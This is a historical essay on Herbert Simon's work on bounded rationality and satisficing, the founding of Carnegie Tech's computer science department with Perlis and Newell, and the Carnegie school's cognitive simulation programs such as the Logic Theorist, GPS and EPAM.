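# Herbert Simon, the founding of computer science at Carnegie, and the Carnegie school of AI

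## How an organization theorist came to computing

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Tech, an engineering school in Pittsburgh that became Carnegie Mellon University in 1967. He took his doctorate in political science and won the Nobel prize in economics for his research on how economic organizations make decisions (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics*, 1978). With Alan Perlis, a mathematician who designed programming languages, and Allen Newell, a younger researcher who became his closest collaborator, Simon made Carnegie Tech one of the first centers of computer science and artificial intelligence. The school founded its computer science department in 1965. Its AI researchers had their own method, called cognitive simulation. They wrote programs meant to solve problems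 by the same steps as a person, then checked the programs against records of people solving those problems.

Much of the evidence for the early years comes from memories the founders recorded decades later, and their accounts do not always agree.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Simon entered the University of Chicago in 1933 wanting to give the social sciences the mathematical rigor of physics, as he recalled in his autobiographical sketch *Herbert Simon*. He found his lifelong subject in 1934–35, in a student field study of how his home city, Milwaukee, ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly, and the heads of the two agencies quarreled constantly over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to Simon's economics textbooks, the agencies should move money from one use to the other until the last dollar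 brought the same benefit in each.

Simon (1978) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that the two officials couldn't do this because nobody could measure what an extra dollar spent on either activity bought, and because they did not share an idea of what a playground was. The public works head saw it as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation head saw it as a place where children played together with adult guidance. Each man judged spending by the goal closest to his own work.

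Economic theory at the time described a person who knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, and can rank those consequences on a single scale. Simon used the term bounded rationality for the more ordinary condition, in which people try to be rational with limited knowledge and limited power to calculate. The phrase first appeared in print in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, some years after the idea. In a 1955 paper, Simon proposed a theory of how people choose within these limits. He later gave its central mechanism the name satisficing, which means searching until a good enough alternative turns up and then stopping.

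Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* uses the example of selling a house. The owner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Suppose offers of $13,500, $14,200 and $15,600 arrive a week apart, and the owner must answer each before seeing the next. The owner turns down the first two and takes the third. A better offer might have come the week after, but to know whether waiting was worthwhile, the owner would need the odds of every future offer and the cost of each week's delay. Taking the first acceptable offer requires only the $15,000 figure, which psychologists call an aspiration level.

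Simon also stated the rule in general form. Let S be the set of possible outcomes, and let V(s), the value of an outcome s, be either 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory). The chooser picks a subset S′ of outcomes for which V(s) = 1, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside S′. Such an action may not exist, or there may be several. Simon's remedy was to let the aspiration level rise when good alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. In the RAND Corporation draft of the paper, Simon (1953), *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can also widen the range of actions under consideration. More persistent choosers rely more on widening the search and less on lowering their aspiration level.

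One objection is that this is ordinary optimizing with the cost of search added in. The economist George Stigler built a theory of search along those lines in 1961, and Simon had himself shown that the house sale could be modeled that way. Simon replied that the chooser would then have to estimate the costs and returns of further search, in a situation already too complicated to calculate. The survey *Satisficing* (2022), which covers more than sixty years of research, concludes that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing under risk, where the chooser knows the odds, but can do very well under uncertainty, where the odds are unknown.

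The 1955 paper also has a footnote about chess. Sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow something like 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon worked through two positions by hand, looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, and made a rough estimate that he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each. His theory of choice now had the form of a procedure that a machine might carry out, with a starting point, a test and a rule for stopping.

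### The Graduate School of Industrial Administration

By then Simon was teaching in a business school, an unlikely home for such work. William Larimer Mellon, the founder of Gulf Oil, had given Carnegie Tech $5 million in endowment and $1 million for a building to start the Graduate School of Industrial Administration (GSIA). Simon dated the gift to 1948 in *Constructing a University*, but to 1949, the year he moved to Pittsburgh, in his Nobel sketch. Mellon's experience in industry had persuaded him that technical firms needed executives who understood both management and science, and the school was to take students who already had degrees in science or engineering. According to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, the economist William Cooper invited Simon to visit in 1948, and a job offer followed.

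The new school had money, mathematically able students and no established way of teaching. Business teachers elsewhere relied on the case study, according to *Our History and Impact*, from the Tepper School (as GSIA is now called). Simon, Cooper and the dean, G. L. Bach, wanted to build on economics and behavioral science instead.

They also had practical reasons to care about computation. In one project Simon, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth asked how a factory should set production and employment when sales go up and down. Holding extra stock smooths the work but costs money, and finding the exact best plan took more calculation than anyone could manage. To get a rule that managers could compute, the group assumed that every cost followed a quadratic curve. The best decision is then a simple linear formula that requires only the expected level of sales, not the full range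 of possibilities. Simon described the result as optimal for the simplified world of the model and at best satisfactory for the real one.

Edward Feigenbaum, later a leading AI researcher, was an electrical engineering undergraduate when he found a GSIA course called "Ideas and Social Change" in the catalog. He recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) that the instructor, the political scientist James March, began with game theory. March hired him to work on social psychology experiments and introduced him to Simon.

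### The air-defense simulations at RAND

Simon also consulted for RAND, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, that served the US Air Force. He worked out much of the satisficing model there, in discussions with four colleagues during the summer of 1952. He had met Newell earlier that year.

Newell, born in San Francisco in 1927, had studied physics at Stanford, where he took classes from George Polya, a mathematician who wrote about how people discover proofs. Polya called the art of discovery "heuristic", and a heuristic came to mean a rule of thumb that narrows a search without guaranteeing a solution. After a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton, Newell left for RAND and began running experiments on small groups. These went badly because his subjects, who included the logician Stephen Kleene and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, worked out the answer in their heads and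 acted on it, Newell recalled in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991). He concluded that he needed a task too complex for anyone to solve that way.

The Systems Research Laboratory gave him one. Newell and three psychologists, John Kennedy, Robert Chapman and William Biel, built a copy of the Air Force's radar direction center at Tacoma, Washington. They put it behind a billiard room in Santa Monica for lack of space (Baum, *The System Builders*, 1981). The crew watched radar scopes, compared the tracks with flight plans, decided which aircraft might be hostile and sent up interceptors. Twenty-eight college students formed the first crew, which worked from February to June 1952, according to a RAND memorandum reprinted in SDC's *Some Documents of Historical Interest*. SDC was the company RAND later spun off to train air-defense crews. Military crews replaced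 the students in the three later experiments, which ran until 1954.

The crews coped even as the researchers kept adding aircraft. Chapman (1957), in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, reported that the load a crew could carry rose "several fold". Newell remembered a gain of orders of magnitude, but Chapman's estimate is safer to rely on because he wrote within three years of the last experiment. The crews managed the extra load by learning to tell important information from unimportant and to take shortcuts in handling it. Simon had argued that organizations cope with complexity in this way, and the researchers had now recorded a team learning to do it.

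Newell's job was to produce the radar pictures. No available equipment could generate moving blips for the scopes, so he went to RAND's computing center and found Cliff Shaw, a quiet programmer. Shaw was working with IBM card-programmed calculators, which came just before stored-program computers. They had a calculator compute where each aircraft would be and print the result as a pattern of 1s and 8s on a long roll of paper. The paper sat in a backlit box and moved forward every thirty seconds, like the sweep of a radar. According to Baum, a two-hour exercise for a small center took over a million calculations.

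Most of that work was arithmetic, but the output was a map, on which an 8 marked an airplane's position rather than a quantity. Simon (1997), in the memoir *Allen Newell*, wrote that the maps showed Newell, Shaw and himself that computers "could do more than arithmetic" because they could arrange symbols that stood for things. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, thinking along similar lines, had already described how a computer might play chess. In 1952 Simon sketched an extension of Shannon's scheme, though none of the three programmed his design. In the summer of 1954, on a drive to watch some Air Force exercises, Simon and Newell talked at length about using a computer to simulate human problem solving, but they then went back to studying organizations.

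### Selfridge's seminar and Newell's move

That autumn, a talk at RAND by Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory changed Newell's plans. Selfridge described a primitive but working program that learned to recognize letters and other patterns. Newell told the Charles Babbage Institute that he saw at once how a computer could process arbitrary information and adapt. He repeated the whole lecture to Shaw, and over the weekend he designed a similar system to model the air-defense crews. Both he and Simon called the episode a conversion experience.

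Simon dates the seminar to September 1954 and Newell to mid-November. Newell was describing his own experience, which gives his date some weight, but he was recalling it thirty-seven years later. On either date, the seminar came after the summer drive and before March 1955, when Newell presented a design for a chess-playing machine at a computer conference in the western United States.

Simon's ideas are easy to recognize in that design. The machine was to set itself goals and subgoals, use aspiration levels to decide when to stop searching, and accept moves that were good enough. At the conference Walter Pitts, known for mathematical models of nerve cells, said that the other speakers were imitating the nervous system, while Newell was imitating "the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". Newell never built the machine, though he and his colleagues later used parts of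 the design.

Newell had already arranged to leave for Pittsburgh. He turned down a junior fellowship at a new center for the behavioral sciences at Stanford because he preferred to work with Simon, and he arrived early in 1955. Officially, he came to continue the organization studies and earn a doctorate in industrial management. RAND kept him on its payroll as a one-man outpost, and Shaw collaborated from Santa Monica, where RAND had its own computer.

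Newell and Simon soon moved from studying organizations to studying how individuals solve problems. Newell thought he had turned his attention to individuals because of the computer, which offered a model of one person's reasoning. Simon and his colleagues at GSIA felt they could not explain decisions in firms without a better theory of how people solve problems. The chess project became a geometry project and then a logic project, and by December 1955 Newell and Simon had worked out the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, by hand. Feigenbaum was one of six students in Simon's class on mathematical models when it met again in January 1956. He remembered Simon announcing that over Christmas he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine". Carnegie Tech did not yet own a computer. When the students asked what he meant by a machine, Simon handed them the manual for an IBM 701.

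### Perlis and the two Carnegie schools

Perlis joined them later in 1956 from Purdue University. He was a Pittsburgh native with a chemistry degree from Carnegie Tech and a doctorate in mathematics from MIT. Newell and Simon used the computer to find out how people think, but Perlis was interested in programming itself and the languages people used for it. Early programmers wrote out a machine's instructions one by one, in numerical or abbreviated codes. Perlis wanted them to write something close to ordinary algebra and have a program, called a compiler, translate it. When Feigenbaum began graduate work that September, Perlis had nearly finished a compiler called the Internal Translator. Feigenbaum recalled that it filled all but two of the 2,000 words of storage on the machine it ran on, which left almost no room for correcting its errors.

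The name "Carnegie school" now has two meanings, and both cover Simon's work. Economists and management scholars use it for the work on organizations that Simon, March and the economist Richard Cyert did at GSIA. (Some stretch it to include Muth's theory of rational expectations, which was also developed there but assumes that people make the best possible use of their information.) In the history of AI, it means Newell, Simon and their students, who treated programs as theories of human thought. The first group studied firms and the second studied individuals solving problems, but both described a reasoner that cannot examine every possibility, so it searches among a few and stops at one that is good enough.

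Feigenbaum's first large program belonged to both schools, and it ran on Perlis's compiler. He wrote it for a term paper in Cyert's economics course, to simulate two companies setting prices in the market for tin cans. Each company searched for a satisfactory decision instead of calculating the most profitable one. Cyert and March joined the project, and Feigenbaum presented the work to the American Economic Association in December 1958. According to Feigenbaum, the association's journal had rejected the paper on the grounds that simulation was not economics. *Behavioral Science* published it in 1959.

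## How the department was built, and what Simon did

Carnegie Tech had most of its computer science department in place before it formally created one. The school opened a Computation Center in 1956 and a graduate program in 1961, and the Defense Department began paying for the work in 1962. Perlis ran much of this. Simon spent a good part of those years remaking the psychology department, and the two efforts shared people, machines and money.

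### The Computation Center

Simon recalled in his memoir of Newell that Carnegie Tech's first computer arrived with Perlis in about 1956. It was an IBM 650, and it went into the basement of GSIA. Newell thought it odd that a highly technical college got its computing through the business school. He told the Charles Babbage Institute that the people at the other end of campus "just didn't much care", though he supposed the basement also happened to have room.

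Universities across the country were opening computation centers at the time, using their own funds and free machines from IBM. GSIA could easily afford to take part. It had an endowment, the Ford Foundation was putting money into business schools, and Simon had a Carnegie Foundation grant that Newell remembered as $40,000. Newell could not recall anyone in those years asking whether there was money to do something.

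Newell and Simon still did most of their own computing at RAND. Newell worked with Shaw by teletype from his Pittsburgh apartment for up to eight hours a day, over a line that cost RAND $800 a month. The teletype clanked so much that the neighbors thought the apartment was a bookmaker's.

Around 1960 the center replaced the 650 with a larger computer, the G-20, and moved to the top floor of the engineering building. The following year four departments agreed to run a joint graduate program called Systems and Communication Sciences. Perlis, Simon and Newell all belonged to it, and Newell left RAND's payroll that year for a professorship at Carnegie Tech. The program had perhaps fifteen students, who worked in the Computation Center rather than in separate departments. At first the program had no money of its own.

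### Simon and the psychology department

By then Simon and Newell believed that the future of psychology lay in artificial intelligence and the study of cognition. Simon moved his office to the psychology department in 1962, according to *A Century of CMU Psychology* (Rea, 2016). His formal position changed later. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* lists him at GSIA from 1949 to 1965.

Newell recalled that Simon had "torn the psychology department apart" because he thought nothing interesting could happen there as it stood. Simon pushed out the department's head but did not want the job himself. He told the story in his 1991 autobiography, though Newell did not think he had named the man.

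They chose Bert Green, who ran the psychology group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as the new head. Green had trained at Princeton in psychometrics, the mathematical measurement of mental abilities and traits. He had since built BASEBALL, a program that answered questions in English about baseball games, using the programming language that Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed for their own work. Simon and Newell already knew Green. In the summer of 1958 they directed a three-week institute at RAND on the simulation of thinking, sponsored by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). SSRC's *Simulating Cognition* describes the institute, and its *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* lists Green among twenty participants, seventeen of them psychologists.

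The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) paid for the department's new direction. Newell remembered a grant of $300,000 to $350,000 a year for seven or eight years, which would come to between $2.1 million and $2.8 million. The researchers did not have to specify their experiments in advance. Part of the money went to studies of people thinking aloud as they solved problems.

Accounts differ on who won the grant. Rea credits Simon. Simon, who was there, credited Green and Newell, and he had no reason to play down his own part, except perhaps generosity in a memoir written to honor a friend. Newell said that he and Simon ran the grant together and that Simon gradually took over as Newell became busier with computer science. Most likely, Green and Newell did much of the work to get the money, and Simon did the most to decide how to use it.

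Simon also started the Carnegie Symposium, an annual meeting meant to help attract new faculty to Pittsburgh. David Klahr, a former student of Simon's who became a professor in the department, told Rea that Simon shaped its hiring for years afterward. The department sought rising researchers who built computational models of the mind, among them John Anderson, Marcel Just and Jay McClelland. By then Green, who had stepped down as head after a few years, had returned to psychometrics and left for Johns Hopkins University.

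### ARPA's money and the missing laboratory

Green's most lasting contribution to computer science may have been his connection to J. C. R. Licklider, who was also a psychologist. In 1962 Licklider went to Washington to run a new computing office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's agency for long-range research. As Newell pieced the story together, Licklider had $300,000 to spend within six weeks when he arrived. He wrote to Green and promised him the money in return for a letter, without requiring a proposal from Carnegie Tech.

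The money was for research in information processing, so Perlis and Newell, rather than the psychology department, took charge of it. Newell was unsure how many years it covered. His interviewer, Arthur Norberg, believed it was the first installment of a grant worth more than a million dollars.

Simon contributed to this indirectly, since his upheaval in psychology had brought Green to Pittsburgh. Simon's reputation probably helped too. When Norberg asked whether Licklider and his successors had been betting on Newell and Simon, Newell agreed and added Green. Newell also doubted that Licklider knew much about Carnegie, and could not remember him ever visiting.

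ARPA soon wanted proposals, but it didn't require much of them. In 1964 Newell wrote a longer one, arguing that Carnegie Tech should be one of the agency's "centers of excellence". Around then, he thought, ARPA began to guarantee three years of support and to extend the guarantee by a year every year. A proposal only had to describe work three years away, which nobody could describe in detail. Newell called it the greatest funding arrangement he had ever heard of.

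Budgeting within Carnegie was just as loose. The whole school used the Computation Center, and separating out ARPA's expenses would have been a nuisance, so ARPA agreed to pay 55 percent of the center's total cost and the school 45 percent, with no questions asked. ARPA money also helped support every member of the computer science faculty, whatever their field. Graduate students were paid from a shared fund, so they could choose an adviser without asking who had a grant.

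This is largely why Carnegie Tech never had an AI laboratory. A laboratory usually has its own budget, staff and projects. At Carnegie, the money went to the whole group, the school hired people into computer science rather than AI, and neither Perlis nor Newell believed in projects. Much of the research on thinking was in psychology anyway. Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science 1966 Research Review* (1966), the department's annual report, left out models of human behavior, which it described as a major concern of the psychology department.

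Newell was proud of how well people cooperated under this system, but he did not think it had been especially productive. "We didn't do very much in the '60s," he said. He and Perlis had used the ARPA money to support students and faculty who were already doing what they wanted, and had never asked what large new thing it might make possible. That began to change at the end of the decade, after Raj Reddy arrived from Stanford.

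### Mellon's $5 million and the 1965 department

In 1965 Carnegie Tech turned the graduate program into a department, with Perlis as its head. Richard K. Mellon, a Pittsburgh banker, supplied $5 million. Physics Today's *New computer department* (1965) reported in August that the school expected to spend $2 million on a 60,000-square-foot building, $1.25 million on five years of research, $1 million on an advanced computer and $750,000 on a named professorship. The article called the new unit the Department of Computer and Information Sciences. The department planned to take only graduate students at first and add undergraduate programs within a few years.

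Newell remembered the same research and computer money but only $1 million for the building. The published figures are more reliable because they date from the time of the gift and add up to exactly $5 million, whereas Newell's version would leave $1.75 million for a single chair.

Simon took the chair and became the Richard King Mellon Professor of Computer Sciences and Psychology. The research money came to $250,000 a year. Newell, who ran the committee in charge of it, decided that computer science already had enough money, so until late in the grant he gave it to people elsewhere in the university who wanted to use computing in their own work. By 1991 he thought that, in hindsight, he would have allocated it quite differently.

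The gift was not really the reason the department was created, though the school told the foundation that it was. Newell called this an internal joke. He also said the gift had begun as something else, before campus politics turned it into a welcome present for the new president, Guyford Stever.

Carnegie Tech can fairly be called one of the first centers of computer science, but its department was not the first. Purdue, which Perlis had left in 1956, opened a computer science department in 1962, and Stanford opened one in January 1965, about six months before Carnegie Tech. The joint graduate program of 1961 is older than all three departments.

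The new department had a small staff. Its 1966 report lists sixteen faculty and research staff, six of them visitors, and about fifty graduate students. By then the department was called Computer Science, rather than the name Physics Today had used.

### The 1967 letter to *Science*

Many academics doubted that computer science was a science. The department's three best-known professors replied in a short letter to the journal *Science*, titled *Computer Science* (Newell, Perlis and Simon, 1967). They argued that wherever there are phenomena, there can be a science to describe and explain them. Botany is the study of plants and astronomy is the study of stars, they wrote, so "computer science is the study of computers".

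Newell, Perlis and Simon then answered six objections. Perhaps the most serious was that people make computers and can make them however they like, so computers obey no fixed laws that a science could discover. They replied that people already described and explained computers every day, and that the same reasoning would exclude silicones from chemistry, superconductivity from physics and hybrid corn from zoology.

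The examples are better than the first reply. Describing a machine doesn't show that it follows general laws, because a repair manual describes a machine too. But nobody doubts that chemists find laws when they study a compound made in a laboratory.

Another objection was that computer science is the study of algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs carry out, and that the machines are incidental. The three men answered that they used "computers" to mean "living computers", the hardware together with its programs and everything that goes with them. They also noted that the founders of the field's main professional society had named it the Association for Computing Machinery.

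Newell, Perlis and Simon also considered the objection that the computer is only an instrument, like a thermometer, useful to other sciences but hardly a subject in itself. They replied that the computer was so new and complex that no existing science covered its behavior, and that studying it led to more study of computers. They also addressed the worry that the meaning of "computer" would change, answering that the subject matter of every science changes as people learn more. Astronomy, for example, did not originally include the gas between the stars.

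The last two objections were that computer science was a branch of electronics, mathematics or psychology, and that it belonged to engineering. Newell, Perlis and Simon replied to the first that phenomena define a science's focus but not its boundaries, and that biology and chemistry remain sciences even though biochemistry exists. To the second, they replied that computers belong to both science and engineering, just as physicists and electrical engineers both study electricity.

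The department's founders wanted different things from a computer. The definition suited them because Perlis didn't have to call his work a branch of Newell and Simon's, or the reverse.

Newell and Simon used the definition again in 1975, when they accepted the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Their lecture, which is among University at Buffalo's *Required Readings for CSE/PHI 4/584* (2007), also has a better answer to the objection about man-made things. They treated each new machine or program as an experiment. A researcher who builds a program to prove theorems does not know beforehand whether there will be too many possible steps for it to work through. A few runs and a look inside the program will show what went wrong, so the researcher does not need a hundred copies. Researchers choose a program's design but have to discover how it behaves, so there can be a science of programs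 even though people make them.

### Who founded the department

Simon wrote in his memoir that Newell was "a major figure along with Perlis and myself" in pushing the graduate program forward and then creating the department.

Newell remembered the founding differently, calling it "an absolute non-event". He and Perlis discussed it a couple of times and agreed that it was right, and then Perlis did it. Newell never attended a meeting about it. In the same interview, he recalled that around 1970 the department was down to about seven people, including him but not Simon.

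These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Newell was talking about the formal step in 1965, which mattered little to him because the students, the faculty and the ARPA money were already in place. Simon was describing the longer effort that began by 1961, and Newell agreed that Simon belonged to the joint program. Newell also went to no meetings, so he couldn't say from experience whether Simon went to any. Still, Newell, who worked with Simon for decades and had no evident reason to slight him, described no particular role for him in setting up the department.

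The records of 1966 also suggest that Simon was peripheral to the department. The contents page of the annual report gives his new Mellon title, but the faculty list gives him as professor of industrial administration and psychology and associate dean of GSIA. His contribution to the report was an essay, from "a user's point of view", on time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once.

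Later writers have sometimes given Simon more credit. In an article for the fiftieth anniversary of computing on campus, Carnegie Mellon University (2006) wrote of "Simon's Computation Center". The name fits the center's location, in the building of GSIA, where Simon was a leading figure, but Perlis ran the center. By 1966 it had a separate director, David Nickerson, and its recorded use seems much closer to Perlis's work than to Simon's. In May of that year users ran about 20,000 programs. About 46 percent used ALGOL, a language Perlis had helped design, and about 3 percent used IPL-V, the list-processing language from Newell, Shaw and Simon's group. In a typical month the psychology department accounted for about one program in eighty.

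For a time Perlis headed the mathematics department, the computer science department and the Computation Center at once. Newell called him "one of the world's great non-administrators" and thought he could manage all three only because he did not believe in administration. Perlis made decisions quickly and dealt with the Air Force officers who handled ARPA's contracts, while Newell wrote the main proposals. Newell considered Perlis's technical work fairly modest, but thought he mattered because he understood what computer science should be and persuaded the rest of the field in conversation and at conferences. Newell believed this was why Perlis won the first Turing Award, in 1966.

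Klahr and Kotovsky (2001) wrote in *A Life of the Mind* that Simon "created, rearranged, sacked, supported, and integrated" parts of the university without ever being an official head, dean or provost. They were former students writing just after his death, and they passed over his years as associate dean. But their description fits his role in psychology, where he changed the department's leadership, research and hiring without becoming its head. He deserves the main credit for its turn to cognition. In computer science, he helped found the joint program and was a large part of the reason Newell, and then Green, came to Pittsburgh, but Perlis did most of the work of building the department.

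### Perlis leaves

The department nearly broke up within a few years. Five or six of its people left around the end of the 1960s, including most of its theorists. Robert Floyd, who had worked out a way to prove that a program does what its author intends, went to Stanford. On Christmas Eve 1970, Perlis announced that he was going to Yale. Newell had just reached a rented beach house in California when Reddy telephoned with the news.

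Money was also short. During the Vietnam War, ARPA told the department to submit no proposals for three years and to live on what it had saved. After that the agency funded one year at a time, and sometimes the department didn't know whether it would get the money until a month or two into the year. Newell and his colleagues asked the university to give the department its own reserve. The president was now Richard Cyert, the economist whose course had produced Feigenbaum's tin-can simulation. After a couple of years of talks, they got a one-time sum of $100,000.

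So few faculty remained that all of them sat on the committee to find a new head. They were considering candidates when Joseph Traub, a numerical analyst who had made his name at Bell Labs, told them he wanted the job. Newell said people weren't supposed to do that, and he never saw it work for anyone else. The committee thought it was taking a risk, but Traub liked administration, which hardly anyone else there did, and he set about rebuilding the faculty. In 1988 the department's successor became the School of Computer Science, equal in status to the business school, whose basement had housed the first computer.

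## How cognitive simulation worked

Newell and Simon wanted a theory of thinking exact enough to run on a computer. In a memoir of Newell on the National Academy of Sciences website (2024), Simon wrote that Newell pursued this aim steadily from the autumn of 1955, with "four or five substantial diversions", one of which was helping to establish computer science at Carnegie.

In its mature form, the method was a cycle. The researchers chose a task, usually a puzzle with clear rules, and asked someone to solve it while talking. They recorded and transcribed the talk to produce a thinking-aloud protocol. They coded the transcript phrase by phrase, noting what the person knew at each point (the state) and what the person did to change it (the operation). They then wrote a program that used the same operations, ran it on the same problem and compared its trace, a printed record of its steps, with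 the transcript. Where the two differed, they revised the program and ran it again. A program that reached the answer by steps no person takes might be useful, but it did not explain how people think.

Simon and Newell sometimes began by studying a person, but in a 1971 article adapted from the last chapter of their book *Human Problem Solving*, they put writing a working program before collecting detailed recordings. The programmer would draw on whatever psychologists already knew about people and leave out abilities that people lack, such as very fast arithmetic.

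### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon worked through the Logic Theorist by hand before running it on a computer. The program proved theorems in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", taken from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Simon recalled in his autobiography that in January 1956 his wife, his children and several graduate students acted out the program by following instructions on cards. By August, Shaw had it producing proofs on RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC.

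The Logic Theorist worked backward from the theorem it was trying to prove to some earlier result that would yield it. The alternative was to start from the axioms and derive everything that follows until the theorem appeared, but the number of results grows so fast that this is hopeless for all but the shortest proofs.

The theorem (p⊃~p)⊃~p means that if a statement implies its own denial, it is false. Here ~ stands for "not", ∨ for "or" and ⊃ for "if ... then". The proof starts from one of the axioms, (A∨A)⊃A. Substituting ~p for A gives (~p∨~p)⊃~p. *Principia* defines p⊃q as ~p∨q, so replacing ~p∨~p with p⊃~p gives the theorem.

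When substitution didn't work, the program could replace the problem with a new one. To prove B, it could look for a known result of the form A⊃B and then try to prove A. To prove A⊃C, it could look for A⊃B and then try to prove B⊃C. The new problem might be easier than the old one but wasn't guaranteed to be, so these methods were heuristics in Polya's sense.

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*, in order, and let it use theorems it had already proved to prove later ones. It proved 38. About half of those took less than a minute, and a few took between fifteen and forty-five minutes.

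The program needed a new way to use memory. A programmer could not know in advance how many subproblems it would create or how long each expression would be, and so could not set aside a fixed block of storage for each. Newell, Shaw and Simon stored every expression as a list. Each cell held a symbol and the address of the next cell, which could be anywhere in memory, so the program could insert or remove a symbol by changing an address. The 1975 Turing Award citation, printed with Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, described the two winners as "apparently the inventors of list processing". Shaw did not share the award, but the encyclopedia entry *Newell, Allen* credits all three men with the first list-processing language, which seems fairer.

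The Logic Theorist was a rough model of human thinking. Newell, Shaw and Simon compared it with people only in general terms, noting that both looked for possible solutions, tested them and followed up clues. When they studied recordings of students working on logic problems, they found that the students kept comparing what they had with what they wanted, which the program didn't do.

### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

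Newell, Shaw and Simon made that comparison the basis of their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they began in 1957. GPS used means-ends analysis, in which the program finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then applies an operation known to reduce that difference. If the operation can't be applied to the present state, the program makes it a new goal to reach a state where it can, and repeats the procedure for that goal.

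GPS had three kinds of goal, which were to turn one object into another, to reduce a difference, and to apply an operation. For logic, the objects were expressions and the operations were twelve rules for rewriting them. The programmers supplied a table of which rules affected which differences, and ranked the differences by importance, with a missing letter at the top and the order of the letters at the bottom. Any difference in a whole expression ranked above any difference inside one of its parts.

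One of their examples was to turn R·(~P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R, where the dot means "and".

| Present expression | Difference from the goal | Rule tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R·(~P⊃Q) | R is on the left, not the right | Rule 1: A·B becomes B·A | (~P⊃Q)·R |
| (~P⊃Q)·R | The left part has ⊃, not ∨ | Rule 5: A∨B becomes ~(~A·~B) | Rule does not fit |
| (~P⊃Q)·R | The left part has ⊃, not ∨ | Rule 6: A⊃B becomes ~A∨B | (P∨Q)·R |
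| (P∨Q)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Rule 1: A∨B becomes B∨A | (Q∨P)·R |

GPS moved R before dealing with the ⊃ because R's position was a difference in the whole expression. It then tried rule 5, which its table listed as a rule that changes connectives. But rule 5 needs a ∨ to work on, and getting a ∨ was already the goal. GPS rejected any subgoal that was no easier than the goal it served, so it dropped rule 5 and went on to rule 6. With ~P in place of A, rule 6 gives ~~P∨Q, which simplifies to P∨Q.

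Those three changes took sixteen goals and subgoals. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, printed the trace of a computer run on this same problem. The computer ran 35,592 cycles of its programming language before GPS printed the two expressions it was to work on. Each goal in that version took up 100 to 150 words of memory, so sixteen goals would have filled 1,600 to 2,400 of the JOHNNIAC's 4,096 words. The group soon moved the program to IBM machines with about eight times as much memory.

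GPS was "general" in the sense that its core dealt with objects, operations and differences in the abstract and contained nothing about logic. A separate part supplied the facts of each task. Thomas Wolf of the CBS television network suggested one test, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Simon and Newell reported in the magazine Computers and Automation (1961) that GPS solved it after some reorganization but without any new kinds of goal or method. Two years later, Newell described only two tasks as complete in GPS-2-2, logic and the river crossing.

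Simon and Newell presented GPS as literally a theory. It implied that college students solve problems of this sort by means-ends analysis, though not necessarily consciously. To account for their brighter subjects, they had to add planning to GPS. To turn cos²x + sin²x into tan x cot x, for example, GPS could first solve the simpler problem of getting from "an expression with cos and sin" to "an expression with tan and cot", then use that solution as an outline for the full problem.

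### The trace and the transcript

The best-known comparison is in Newell and Simon's 1961 paper *GPS, a Program that Simulates Human Thought*. An engineering student stood at a blackboard with the twelve rules, probably unaware that they belonged to logic. He had to turn (R⊃~P)·(~R⊃Q) into ~(~Q·P), a harder problem than the one above, and this required eliminating the letter R. Rule 8 would discard half of the expression. Rule 7 would merge the two R's into one, but only if both halves had a ∨ and both R's had the same sign.

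| GPS | The student |
|---|---|
| Applied rule 8 to each half in turn, lost a letter it needed both times, and gave up on the rule | Considered rule 8 and rejected it without trying it, because it would remove P or Q |
| Set out to use rule 7, and applied rule 6 to the left half and then to the right to replace the ⊃ signs | Wanted to get rid of the ⊃ signs, and asked for rule 6 on both halves at once so that rule 7 might follow |
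| Found that one R was negated and the other wasn't, and applied rule 6 to the right half again | Noticed the same mismatch, and went back to the point before he had used rule 6 on the right half |
| Arrived at (~R∨~P)·(~R⊃Q) and could not use rule 7 because of the remaining ⊃ | Arrived at the same expression and met the same obstacle |

GPS and the student identified the same features, chose the same rules and got stuck in the same place, but they responded differently to the mismatched R's. GPS applied another rule to the current expression, whereas the student looked back over his work and said, "I should have used rule 6 on only the left-hand side." Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in the program corresponded to this. Their explanation was that the student saw applying rule 6 in reverse as undoing what he had just done.

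They claimed only limited success. In Computers and Automation they wrote that traces and transcripts often followed the same path for up to several minutes. They had found no sign of processes very different from those in GPS, but added that they might not have known how to look for them.

### EPAM and the memorizing of nonsense

GPS did not learn from the problems it solved. For his doctorate under Simon, Feigenbaum took up an old learning task in which people memorize pairs of nonsense syllables and must recall the second when shown the first. His program, EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), stored syllables in a branching series of tests called a discrimination net.

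Suppose EPAM has learned the syllables DAX and JIR. It can tell them apart by the first letter alone. If it is then given DUK, the first letter leads to the place where DAX is stored, so the program has to add another test, perhaps of the last letter. EPAM learned only as much about a syllable as it needed to distinguish it from the others it had been given.

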